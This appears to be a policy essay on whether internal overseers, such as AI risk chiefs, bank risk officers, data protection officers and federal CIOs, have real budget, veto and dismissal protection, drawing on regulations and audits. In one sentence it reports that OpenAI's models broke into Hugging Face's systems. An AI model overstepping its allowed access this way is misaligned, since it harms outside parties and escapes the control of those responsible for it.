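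Responsible-AI work has since become more professional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Studies since 2023 describe more dedicated jobs and established procedures for testing fairness, and some employers now include good documentation in staff performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give the work lower priority than other AI development. Staff still describe small teams, deadlines and budgets set by product units, and resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

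These complaints come largely from people who want more support for their own work, and only two of the studies were controlled experiments. But the review shows that the problem continued after responsible AI was no longer new.

Some newer research supports the view that support from leaders matters. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, commitment from leaders multiplied the odds of each responsible-AI action by 1.94 to 4.42. If 20% of managers would have taken an action without that commitment, about a third to a half would have taken it with that commitment. But committed leaders may also provide more money and staff, and the result does not separate the effect of those resources from that of the leaders' support.

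Other research gives reason to doubt that good tools are enough. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a technology organization that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes. The researchers observed meetings there during 2023 and found that resistance from the staff meant to use the tools was a more pressing problem than improving them. This was only one organization, but better tools can do little to help an overseer whose colleagues believe the tools don't apply to their models.

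### When safety costs money and the evidence is unclear

Overseers who rely on rank and persuasion have the hardest time when a profitable product might be dangerous. A former intern at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. This required predicting the future with near certainty, which he never saw anyone do. Without such proof, the company kept pursuing engagement.

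A dispute at "Fraser Bank", another of Mikes's cases, shows that expertise is not always enough to win an argument. In the 1990s the bank's risk analysts concluded that its fastest-growing unit was taking more risk than the existing method measured. They proposed a new method that would have charged the unit for more capital, making it look less profitable. The unit, which earned more than any other, attacked the method as unusual and accused the head of the risk team of pursuing a vendetta. After two years of argument, he and his team left the bank.

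His successor, who came from the unit that had defeated him, set up a steering group that included the most powerful business units. In November 2002 the group unanimously approved a more conventional method, which raised capital charges across the bank without a radical change for any one unit. Persuasion had some effect, but only after the profitable unit had helped write the rules that would apply to it.

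Influence may also weaken when the bank most needs it. A risk officer at "Bank D" described how standards slip during a boom, when lending that was unacceptable two years earlier starts to look normal. He said local chief executives were paid for results, and nobody rewarded them for caution. Kaplan and Mikes similarly found in their studies of disasters that decision-makers had warning signs, but behavioral biases and organizational barriers kept them from acting.

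Suppose the insurer's overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the claims agent is seriously biased, and that a biased agent would cause $50 million in losses. Delaying the launch long enough to find and fix any bias would cost the insurer $4 million. On these invented figures, the delay is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $10 million. The product chief can still reply that the agent is probably fine, and by the overseer's own estimate there is an 80% chance that this is right. The insurer would also pay for the delay itself, while its customers would bear most of the losses from a biased agent.

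An overseer with a veto could delay a launch when the evidence is inconclusive. High rank makes it easier for her to keep objecting, but someone else still decides what to do in such cases. NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both held high rank when they opposed the launch of Discovery in 2006, but it went ahead.

Her credibility would suffer too. If she gives the same sensible warning about five products, four will probably turn out to be harmless, and colleagues may remember her as someone who worries too much. She could protect her reputation by speaking up only when nearly certain, but then she would stay silent about the claims agent. An overseer who depends on being right has good reason to stay silent in uncertain cases, where caution is most valuable.

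When responsible-AI staff win these arguments, they often do so by citing pressure from outside the company. Rakova and colleagues found that the most common reasons for companies to act were disastrous press coverage and falling media tolerance. Deng and colleagues report that staff frequently use existing or expected regulation to gain support. A manager who doubts the overseer's evidence may still take a possible fine seriously.

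## The case that only outside rules can bind a company

When responsible-AI staff win an argument by mentioning a possible fine, they are using a power that comes from outside the company and that nobody inside can cancel. Some people believe that only this kind of power lasts. On this view, giving the insurer's head of AI risk a bigger budget, a veto or a seat among the top executives matters little, because the chief executive could take any of them back as soon as it got in the way of something valuable.

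Lasting restraint would then have to come from people whom the chief executive cannot overrule. Legislators can require a company to employ an overseer and specify what she must have. Regulators can inspect the company and fine it, and courts can reverse her dismissal or award damages to people harmed by the product. Independent directors, who have no other job at the company, can keep control over hiring and firing the overseer, but their own positions may not be secure. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

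Outside rules can also make it easier for a company to be cautious. A company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but it loses fewer if the rival has to run the same test. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made this part of his case for regulation and legal liability after the White House accord in September 2026. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes him as wanting to change "the race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making".

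How well a rule binds a company depends on how much it costs to break. Suppose launching now instead of in three months is worth $50 million to a company, and overriding the overseer's objection would cost it $5 million in resignations and bad press. The chief executive would launch now. A law forbidding this, with a $1 million fine and an even chance of getting caught, would add only $500,000 to the expected cost. But if the fine were 3% of turnover and the company turned over $20 billion, a one-in-ten chance of paying it would add $60 million, making the expected cost higher than the gain from launching now.

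The scenario is invented, but one of its fines matches the maximum for a violation of California's frontier AI law, and the other matches the EU AI Act's percentage cap on fines for developers of general-purpose models. Neither law forbids a company from launching over its own overseer's objection.

### What the current rules require

Six sets of rules or commitments are relevant to overseers inside companies, and four of them deal directly with AI. The other two are the US Justice Department's guidance on compliance programs, which covers all kinds of corporate crime, and EU data protection law, which has required many organizations to employ a privacy overseer since 2018.

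| | Money and staff | Compute | Power to refuse a release | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | "Appropriate" amounts | "Appropriate" amounts | None | Discourages retaliation against people who report risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | "Necessary support" | Not mentioned | Authority over one system in use | None |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | None, unless the company's own published framework grants it | Covers people who report catastrophic dangers |
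| Justice Department guidance (not a legal duty) | Prosecutors ask about it | Prosecutors ask about technology in general | Prosecutors ask whether compliance staff have stopped any deals | Prosecutors ask who decides |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None | None |
| EU data protection law | "Necessary" resources | Not mentioned separately | None | Covers dismissal for doing the job |

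### The EU code and the AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic" risks, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code a voluntary tool in a statement published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Companies can comply with the Act by other means, and Meta declined to sign the code.

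The code comes closer than the other rules to giving an overseer a budget. Under its eighth commitment (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), companies define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The resources listed in the detailed measures are staff, money, access to information and compute. The board, or whichever body supervises management, has to oversee their allocation. To meet the part on responsibilities, a company can, among other things, make a senior executive such as a chief risk officer responsible for monitoring these risks, provided that person doesn't also run research or products.

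The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for managing the risk, and sets no minimum. A company that gave its safety team 2% of its research compute and a rival that gave 20% could both say they had complied. An official who challenged the first company would have to show what its safety team failed to test and why those tests needed more compute.

The company also decides whether to release the model. It commits to setting criteria for acceptable risk and basing its decision on them, but no particular overseer has to agree. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, normally receives the company's safety report by the time the model goes on the market, but sometimes up to 15 business days later. The office does not have to approve the model before release.

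The AI Office does have powers it can use after the fact. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls since August 2, 2026. Signing the code does not conclusively prove that a company has met its duties. An overseer who was refused compute could therefore become an important witness after an accident, and a chief executive who understood this might hesitate to refuse.

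The AI Act has a separate rule for organizations that use high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, they must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". That support could be a budget, but it could also be a manual and a colleague to call. The article's next paragraph preserves the organization's freedom to arrange its own resources.

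The authority is also narrower than release approval. The people covered by Article 26 watch over a particular system while it runs. Another part of the act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that these people can, where appropriate, disregard an output or stop the system. That could help a recruiter who notices that the software is rejecting every applicant over fifty, but it does not give the organization's head of AI risk the right to block the software's deployment.

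The rule might not cover the insurer's claims agent, because the act's list of high-risk uses in insurance covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, not household claims. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The requirement for authority and support is unchanged, but nobody has had to obey it yet, so there is no record by which to judge it.

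### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model. It must also describe the internal governance that puts the framework into practice. The law lets the company design that governance and does not specify how much money or compute an overseer should get.

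However, the company must follow the framework it publishes. If the framework said that no model could launch without the safety chief's signature, launching without one could cost the company up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 can thus give some legal force to a power that an executive granted. The executive can still take that power back by changing the framework, although the company must publish a material change within 30 days and justify it. The duty to follow the framework also gives a cautious company a reason to leave out the signature requirement and promise only that senior leaders will consider the safety team's views.

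SB 53 protects some overseers more directly. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, which under the law means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

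The protection extends to reports made to a superior, so it might cover a safety chief who loses her job after telling the chief executive that a model could help someone spread a disease. It would not stop the launch, and it would not cover the insurer's overseer, because the insurer doesn't train frontier models and a biased claims agent is not a catastrophe as the law defines it.

Congress has considered something similar. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, covers transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection. Duball reported at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump opposed federal legislation.

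### The Justice Department's questions

When US prosecutors investigate a company for a crime, they consider how seriously it tried to prevent the crime. Good compliance work can help the company avoid charges or pay a smaller fine. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which it revised in September 2024 to cover AI risks, gives prosecutors three main questions to ask, including whether the compliance program has enough resources and power to work.

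In the more detailed questions, prosecutors ask whether the company has ever refused compliance staff the resources they requested, and why. They also ask who decides the pay, promotion and dismissal of those staff, whether they can reach the board directly, and whether their concerns have led the company to stop or change any deals. The 2024 revision added a question comparing the technology a company uses to find business opportunities with the technology it uses to detect risks. An AI company would not do well on that question if it trained its products on a large cluster while its safety team had to wait for chips.

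A company has no duty to act on these questions and can ignore them all without penalty unless prosecutors investigate it for a crime. Much of the harm that AI might do is not a crime by the company that built it. But the questions could strengthen an overseer who knows about them. If the insurer's head of AI risk asks in writing for money to test 40,000 old claims, the person who refuses creates a record that may later need explaining.

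Private lawsuits can have a similar effect. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If a court orders OpenAI to hand over its emails, the staff warnings that executives reportedly dismissed could become evidence against it. Executives may then take warnings more seriously, or they may ask staff to stop sending them by email.

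### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 is the broadest American commitment on overseers inside AI companies, and the six companies that signed it can break it without penalty. It calls for controls on the models and for an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. Duball found no announced way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

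Each company promises to "empower an internal team" to make sure that its controls work as intended and that it fixes any problems, according to the text reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Despite the word "empower", the accord specifies no powers for the team. A company could keep its promise with a team of four who write to the product chiefs and wait for a reply. Because the team only checks whether controls work as intended, it might also have little to say about controls that do so but were too weak to begin with.

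The commitments had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan reports that each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the White House says the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

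Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap or named an auditor, but will find it much harder to tell whether the internal team has enough compute. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company that signs a contract on December 31 will have met its own deadline even if the first audit takes two years.

The accord doesn't define an independent auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favorable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave this gap. The gap also matters to the internal overseer, because an auditor who depends on the chief executive for next year's contract may be a weak ally.

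Supporters can reply that the accord is a first step. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation but notes that questions remain. Mascellino reports that the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so using the present wording, a company would be legally required to empower a team but would have wide freedom to decide what that meant.

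### What happened with data protection officers

The EU already requires some organizations to support an inside overseer. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, obliges public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on privacy law and monitors compliance. The employer must provide the resources needed for the job and involve the officer early in decisions about personal data. It may not tell the officer how to do the work, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

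In the terms used for AI overseers, the officer has strong standing and a legal claim to a budget, but no veto. A company can go ahead despite the officer's objection, although it must still answer to the regulator for what it does.

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated how the role of data protection officer was working in practice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings Europe's authorities together, published the results in January 2024. Most of the officers who replied had clearly defined tasks and received no instructions on how to carry them out. Organizations usually consulted them and followed their advice. But the board also found recurring problems, including insufficient resources, conflicts of interest, and officers who did not report to top management. Some organizations that were required to appoint an officer had still not done so more than five years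 after the law took effect.

The findings come largely from what officers and their employers told regulators. Officers may exaggerate staff shortages, and employers have every reason to deny them. The findings also don't show what the same organizations would have spent without the law. They do show that officers with a legal right to resources don't automatically get them.

Some of the best-known fines involving data protection officers were for conflicts of interest. Belgium's authority fined a company €50,000 in 2020 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. Berlin's authority announced a fine of €525,000 in 2022 against a retail group's subsidiary, whose officer was supposed to monitor two service companies that he also managed. An investigator can establish such a conflict largely from a list of job titles. Understaffing is harder to prove, because the investigator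 must estimate how many staff the officer needs and the employer can dispute that estimate.

Protection from dismissal is easier to enforce than a right to adequate resources, because courts can tell whether someone has been fired. German law goes further than the GDPR and allows an employer to dismiss a legally required data protection officer only for a serious reason. When the company Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018, citing a reorganization, German courts found the dismissal invalid. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that countries may give officers this extra protection as long as it does not undermine the GDPR's aims, for example by keeping an unqualified officer in the job.

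The precedent suggests that lawmakers who want to help AI overseers should write duties that an outsider can check. A rule that only the board may dismiss the safety chief, or that no model may launch without her signature, would leave less room for argument than a promise of appropriate resources. Current AI rules are mostly of the vaguer kind.

Requiring an overseer's signature may create a conflict of interest, though. In a 2023 case about the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden, the Court of Justice held that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organization processes personal data. An overseer who only refuses bad proposals may avoid this conflict, but one who negotiates changes to a product until she can approve it has helped to design it.

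### Box-ticking, ignorance and delay

Critics of outside rules expect companies to respond with paperwork rather than restraint. This may already be happening in Europe. An article by IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, warns that companies preparing for Article 26 tend to point to an organization chart as proof of human oversight. Templates make the paperwork easier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. It draws on the EU code and SB 53 and has a section on allocating appropriate resources, which a real developer could adapt in an afternoon without giving its safety team any more chips.

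People who favor outside rules would answer that even a document with little substance gives an overseer something to cite and a regulator something to check. Better rules could also require numbers, such as the audited compute figures Lifland proposes, so that a company could not comply with an organization chart alone. Companies would then have a motive to relabel ordinary product testing as safety work, so the auditor would need to understand what the compute was used for.

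A second objection is that outsiders know too little. After the accord, Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. A regulator who has never trained a large model may demand the wrong test, and a detailed law may keep requiring a test after researchers have found a better one. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete.

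The objection that regulators lack technical knowledge is strongest against rules about the models themselves. To protect an overseer inside the company, a regulator needs to know whether she had staff, whether she objected, and whether the company launched anyway. The overseer supplies the technical knowledge, and the regulator makes it harder to silence her. This still depends on the company appointing someone competent and independent. A chief executive who cannot dismiss a difficult safety chief has good reason to appoint a compliant one, and a regulator may not be able to tell the difference.

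The third complaint is delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes adopted in 2026 mostly provided more time. The Commission proposed the act in 2021, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The American accord's first deadlines came about three months after it was signed.

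Supporters of regulation accept that restraint brings some delay, since a test that never holds up a launch cannot stop a dangerous one. Governments can also act quickly when they already have the powers they need. The Center for American Progress recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access. The administration did not need the agreement of any committee inside the company. But the episode is a better example of a government overruling a company than of a rule strengthening the people inside it. Officials can also use such a power for reasons that have little to do with an overseer's evidence.

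A rule can also require an overseer without giving her much power. Vought's instructions required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers at a senior level but gave those officers no general veto. Bank risk fell after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened US rules on risk management, though the act also made many other changes.

Lawmakers and presidents can take back what they grant, just as chief executives can. Congress removed some of the Pentagon research office's authority within two years, and the EU postponed its human oversight rule before it applied to anyone. But postponing the rule took a public proposal and votes in the European Parliament, while a chief executive may be able to cancel an overseer's veto in a single meeting.

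## Did budget authority give US agency IT chiefs real control?

In December 2014, Congress passed FITARA, a law that gave federal agency CIOs the right to approve IT budgets and contracts. It is the closest thing to a trial of budget authority for overseers, because it gave similar powers to CIOs at more than twenty agencies at once and GAO has repeatedly checked how the agencies responded.

The law is an imperfect test of budget authority because it covered every large civilian agency, leaving no comparable group without it. CIOs also run many of the systems they oversee. An AI overseer may have to stop a product that works well and earns a lot, which is harder than stopping a government IT project that is already late and over budget.

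### Why Congress strengthened the job

Agencies have had CIOs since the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996. According to GAO's *Information Technology*, a January 2018 audit of IT contracts, the CIO monitors IT programs and advises the agency head on whether to continue, change or end them. The agency head could ignore the advice. Bureaus inside a department often had their own IT money, so their managers could keep spending on a project that the CIO distrusted.

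Expensive IT projects kept failing. The Office of Personnel Management canceled its third attempt to automate federal retirement claims in 2011, after spending about $231 million. The Farm Service Agency halted a ten-year modernization program in 2014 that had cost $423 million, and the White House stopped a weather satellite program after 16 years and almost $5 billion. GAO blamed undisciplined management, including poor planning and weak oversight. These management failures gave Congress a reason to strengthen CIOs, but they don't show that a CIO with a veto would have used it on any of these projects.

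### What FITARA gave CIOs

| Area | What the CIO decides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Budget requests | Whether to approve the agency's IT budget request | Applies only partly to the Pentagon |
| Contracts | Whether the agency may sign an IT contract | Exempts the Pentagon; someone who reports directly to the CIO can approve contracts for less important projects; a committee can decide if the CIO takes full part |
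| Reprogramming | Whether the agency may shift IT money between programs during the year | Covers IT programs only |
| Bureau CIOs | Whether to approve the appointment of CIOs in the agency's bureaus | Covers appointments, not dismissals |

FITARA gave CIOs the power to approve spending, but no new budget of their own and no general right to keep a finished system switched off.

The law also requires the CIO and the project's manager to investigate the causes when a major project stays at high risk for four quarters in a row. If the project is still at high risk a year after that review, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, must refuse it new development money until the CIO decides that the causes have been fixed. Because the money depends on the CIO's decision, this is close to the strongest budget rule an overseer could have.

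OMB's 2015 guidance loosened the contract rule by letting CIOs approve the plan for a purchase instead of each contract. CIOs could also delegate the work to other officials but remained accountable for it. Some loosening was hard to avoid because there were so many contracts. GAO counted almost 110,000 IT contracts at 22 agencies in fiscal 2016, or about 20 per agency each working day.

### How one purchase can escape the CIO

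Suppose a bureau in a large department wants to spend $6 million on software that sorts benefit claims. Its plans should first reach the CIO in the annual budget request, but only if the bureau lists the software as IT. If the bureau includes the cost in the benefits program's general running costs, the CIO may approve an IT budget that leaves it out. A second GAO report, *Information Technology* (2018), found that four departments had nearly $4.6 billion in IT contract spending that they had not clearly tied to any project in their IT portfolios.

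The bureau might instead take the money from another program halfway through the year. The CIO is supposed to approve this too, but Nextgov's *Watchdog* reported that the policies of ten of the 24 largest agencies did not meet the requirement.

Next, somebody has to recognize the purchase as IT. OMB wanted each agency's contracting office to help, because that office sees every purchase. GAO found that 14 of 22 agencies had left their contracting offices out, and that seven relied on the requesting office to declare that it was buying IT. An office that wants to avoid a review has a reason not to declare it. Staff can also misclassify purchases by mistake. Some agencies filed IT training and data analysis under non-IT codes, and one of the official IT codes included elevator repairs. An AI overseer who had to approve every AI purchase would have similar trouble with ordinary software that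 contains an AI feature.

Even if a request reaches the CIO's office, the wrong person may approve it. One Treasury purchase worth over $22 million needed the signature of a senior official in a bureau CIO's office, but an IT project manager approved it. Department CIOs also had no approval authority over purchases by some bureaus, such as the Federal Aviation Administration at the Department of Transportation.

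The CIO may also have too little information to make a decision. A full acquisition plan explains why the agency needs the software, what it will cost and how the work will proceed. In GAO's sample of contracts, CIOs or their delegates had often approved a less detailed document, such as a purchase request. Other purchases had no plan, so the CIO should have reviewed the contract itself but did not.

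Finally, the bureau might modify the contract a year later to add $4 million of new features. Officials at two agencies told GAO that their lists of IT purchases left out contract modifications, so a CIO who relied on such a list might never learn about the extra money.

### What GAO found in 96 contracts

GAO looked for unlisted purchases by comparing the 22 agencies' lists of IT contracts with federal spending data for fiscal 2016. The agencies listed contracts worth $14.7 billion. GAO found another $4.5 billion, so the lists left out almost a quarter of the total. Eight agencies left out more than 40% of their IT contract spending. Some of the difference came from disputes over what counts as IT.

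GAO then randomly selected ten contracts from each of the ten agencies that spent the most on IT, excluding the Pentagon and Homeland Security. Four did not qualify, and only 11 of the remaining 96 had gone through the review OMB required. The Social Security Administration had properly reviewed seven of its ten, the Justice Department three of ten, and the Department of Health and Human Services one of nine. The other seven agencies had properly reviewed none of their 67 contracts.

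GAO reported in its headline findings that the 85 contracts without proper review had a possible value of $23.8 billion. Ten contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for $22.4 billion, and the other 75 for about $1.4 billion. Many of the 85 had received some kind of review. In 26 cases a CIO or delegate had approved a document other than the required plan, and in 16 cases the approver was too junior.

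The timing of GAO's sample also put the agencies at a disadvantage. It covered contracts signed from January 2016 onward, just after OMB's deadline for putting its rules into practice, when some agencies were still writing their procedures. Even so, agencies fell far short of the requirements. None of the 22 CIOs was approving individual contracts as FITARA describes, and only eight agencies had a process that fully met OMB's looser version.

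The audit measured whether CIOs reviewed purchases, but not whether their reviews changed anything. The Social Security Administration's seven approvals might have followed hard questions and several rewrites, or a CIO might have signed them with little scrutiny.

### Budgets and written policies

CIOs had a somewhat larger role in budgets than in contracts. GAO examined eight of OMB's budget requirements at the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, Justice, and the Treasury. Among departments with IT budgets of at least $1 billion, these four had given themselves the two highest and two lowest average scores for following OMB's guidance. GAO chose them for that reason, so they show a range of practice but not what is typical.

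All four departments had rules on how much detail a CIO should get about planned IT spending. None had a procedure to ensure that the CIO checked whether the budget request included sensible estimates of all IT costs. GAO also looked at individual projects in the fiscal 2017 budget. Justice could show that it had fully followed the selected requirements for most of its projects. Health and Human Services and the Treasury could show this only in part, and Energy could not show it for most of its projects. A department could fail this test because it kept poor records, even if the required meetings had taken place.

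Energy later improved. By January 2024 it had satisfied GAO on all nine recommendations addressed to the department, including one on bringing the CIO into budget planning. Its program offices must now send their IT plans to the CIO's office for approval and list each planned contract, with several years of forecast spending and whether the CIO has approved it. An official with this list could spot the $6 million claims system before anyone signed the contract. The department finished this work more than nine years after Congress passed FITARA.

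GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2018) covers more agencies in less depth. It compares the written policies of 24 agencies with the CIO duties set out in laws and guidance in six areas: leadership, strategic planning, workforce, budgeting, investment management and information security. No agency's policies fully covered the CIO's role. Nextgov reported that only Homeland Security, Justice and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fully gave their CIOs a significant part in budget decisions. None fully gave the CIO a significant part in decisions about how to carry out funded IT projects.

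Written policies don't fully show how much power CIOs have. Officials at most agencies told GAO that their CIOs did the work even where no policy required it. But in a survey, all 24 CIOs acknowledged that they were not always very effective in the six areas.

GAO also asked OMB to define what authority a CIO must have before an agency reports that the CIO has authority over its IT spending. OMB agreed in 2018 but had not started the work by January 2025. Without that definition, two agencies can both report that their CIO has authority over most IT spending, even if one CIO can block a purchase and the other only receives a copy of the paperwork.

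### What the congressional scorecard measures

The House Oversight Committee has tried to enforce the law by giving agencies letter grades, usually twice a year. i360Gov's *Agencies improve in FITARA adoption but CIO support struggling* reported that on the third scorecard, in December 2016, nine of the 21 agencies graded on CIO authority got an F. Overall grades improved over the next few years. By the thirteenth scorecard, every agency had at least a C-minus, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Progressed in FITARA Scorecard, But House Considers Reform*.

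In 2022 the committee graded "CIO authority enhancements" by the share of current software projects that agencies themselves certified as using incremental development, which means building software in short stages instead of all at once. Seventeen agencies got an A. Incremental development is sensible, and FITARA requires CIOs to certify it. But the grade covered less than the category's name suggests, and an agency could get an A even if its CIO had never seen most of its contracts.

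Committee staff chose such measures partly because the data were generally public and regularly updated, according to the notes to the seventh edition, *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard*. No comparable public data exist on how often a CIO persuades a bureau to drop a bad project. The committee did give some weight to a CIO's standing. In the sixth edition, *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2018), it lowered an agency's overall grade if the CIO did not report to a sufficiently senior official.

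The scorecard's overall grades mix FITARA with other subjects, such as software licenses and cybersecurity, and the committee keeps changing the mix. MeriTalk reported that eight agencies had slipped and one had improved on the fourteenth scorecard, but the grades alone did not show whether CIOs had lost any power. FedScoop's *One-third of agencies make gains in latest FITARA scorecard* reported that the Department of Education was one of three agencies with an overall A in 2023. But in May 2025, GAO still listed six responsibilities that the department's policies had not given its CIO.

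The scorecard may also have helped CIOs by giving agency heads who had to explain a D at a public hearing a reason to listen to them. At one U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member said it was roughly the fifteenth on the same law and knew of no precedent for that. GAO credits this sustained attention with improving how agencies buy IT. If GAO is right, some of the progress since 2014 came from congressional pressure rather than the CIOs' power over spending.

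### A CIO with a central account

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a useful comparison because, since fiscal 2006, Congress has provided most of its IT money through a single account that its CIO manages. At most departments, bureaus hold much of the IT money and the CIO has to influence how they spend it. If holding the money gives an overseer control, the VA's CIO should have known about and reviewed more purchases than CIOs at those departments.

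GAO's data do not show that a separate IT budget account gave the VA's IT chief more control. The VA had not properly reviewed any of the ten contracts GAO sampled, and it acknowledged that its process did not comply with FITARA. Its list of IT contracts missed 23% of the spending that GAO identified, almost exactly the average for the 22 agencies. The State Department, which had no such account, missed 1%.

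A more favorable interpretation is that a CIO who already holds the money can refuse to release it, and so may see little point in also signing an acquisition plan. Under GAO's test, this would count as a missing review even if the CIO had examined the project closely. The $22.4 billion is also less alarming than it looks, because it includes every option the VA could use over the life of the ten contracts. The department committed about $3.5 billion to IT contracts in all of fiscal 2016.

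The VA's results with projects don't show whether budget authority gave its IT chief real control either. In September 2009, the VA canceled a new system for scheduling medical appointments after spending an estimated $127 million over nine years. The project began before the VA had a central account and ended after the account was created. Central control may have helped stop the project, or it may have allowed three more years of spending on a project that was already failing.

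Gary Barlet, a former CIO of the Postal Service's inspector general's office, tried the opposite arrangement. He said in GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Memo Forces Agencies to Rethink Procurement Oversight* that almost anyone in the office could buy software when he arrived. He required purchases to go through him, but took "not the money, just the authority." He said this saved money through bulk purchases and got rid of incompatible licenses, although it took a lot of persuading. This is one official's account of his own success at a fairly small office, but it suggests that a CIO can gain from seeing every purchase without holding the budget.

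### Ten years after FITARA

GAO found in *IT Portfolio Management* (2024) that none of the 24 agencies fully met the requirement to review all their IT projects every year. Eight agencies had major projects that had stayed at high risk for four quarters, which should have triggered additional reviews. Five of the eight had not done these reviews, and the other three had done reviews that left out things the law requires.

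OMB had not applied the rule that stops new money for long-troubled projects. It told GAO that no project met the law's criteria. GAO replied that it had identified the projects using OMB's own guidance. OMB acknowledged this and said it was clarifying the guidance, but had no progress to report by September 2025. The rule also depends on CIOs' own risk ratings. A CIO could avoid a fight with a powerful bureau by rating its project as medium risk, and the project would never face the review.

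MeriTalk reports that OMB has stopped holding the annual portfolio reviews with agencies, citing a lack of resources. OMB told GAO that it had made the reviews part of its other budget work. GAO estimated that following its advice on the reviews could save $100 million or more. That estimate assumes agencies could eliminate 10% of their duplicate IT spending, and GAO said it could not give a precise figure.

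GAO concluded in *High-Risk Series* (2025) that federal IT projects still fail or run late too often, and that CIOs' oversight has often been ineffective. Agencies and OMB had carried out about three quarters of the 1,881 recommendations GAO had made on the subject since 2010. But GAO found that OMB's commitment to improving IT management had weakened since 2023.

These audits provide little evidence on results, because none tests whether projects cost less or finish sooner when a CIO has more authority. Lists of failed projects can't settle this either, since they omit projects that CIOs improved or quietly stopped. A researcher could compare similar projects before and after each agency gave its CIO a stronger role. The General Services Administration rewrote its policies in 2019 and the Department of Energy had addressed most of its gaps by 2024, so the dates vary enough to be useful.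 However, agencies that strengthen their CIOs early may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain any better results.

### The 2026 plan

In early 2026, the federal CIO, Greg Barbaccia, told agency CIOs that OMB would make sure they had "ultimate decision-making authority" over all IT purchases. Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* describes the plan as part of a long series of attempts to give CIOs more power, including three laws, a 2011 OMB memo and a 2018 executive order. An agency technology executive told the outlet that Barbaccia's wider program was "evolutionary, not revolutionary."

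The policy, *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (Vought, 2026), followed on March 31. It restated the rule that agencies may not sign an IT contract without the CIO's approval, which had been law for more than eleven years. It also introduced a monthly report to OMB, starting in May 2026, in which CIOs at the large civilian agencies had to list the IT contracts they had personally approved and any that their delegates had approved for public-facing digital services. The requirement was due to end after six reports, in October, unless OMB extended it.

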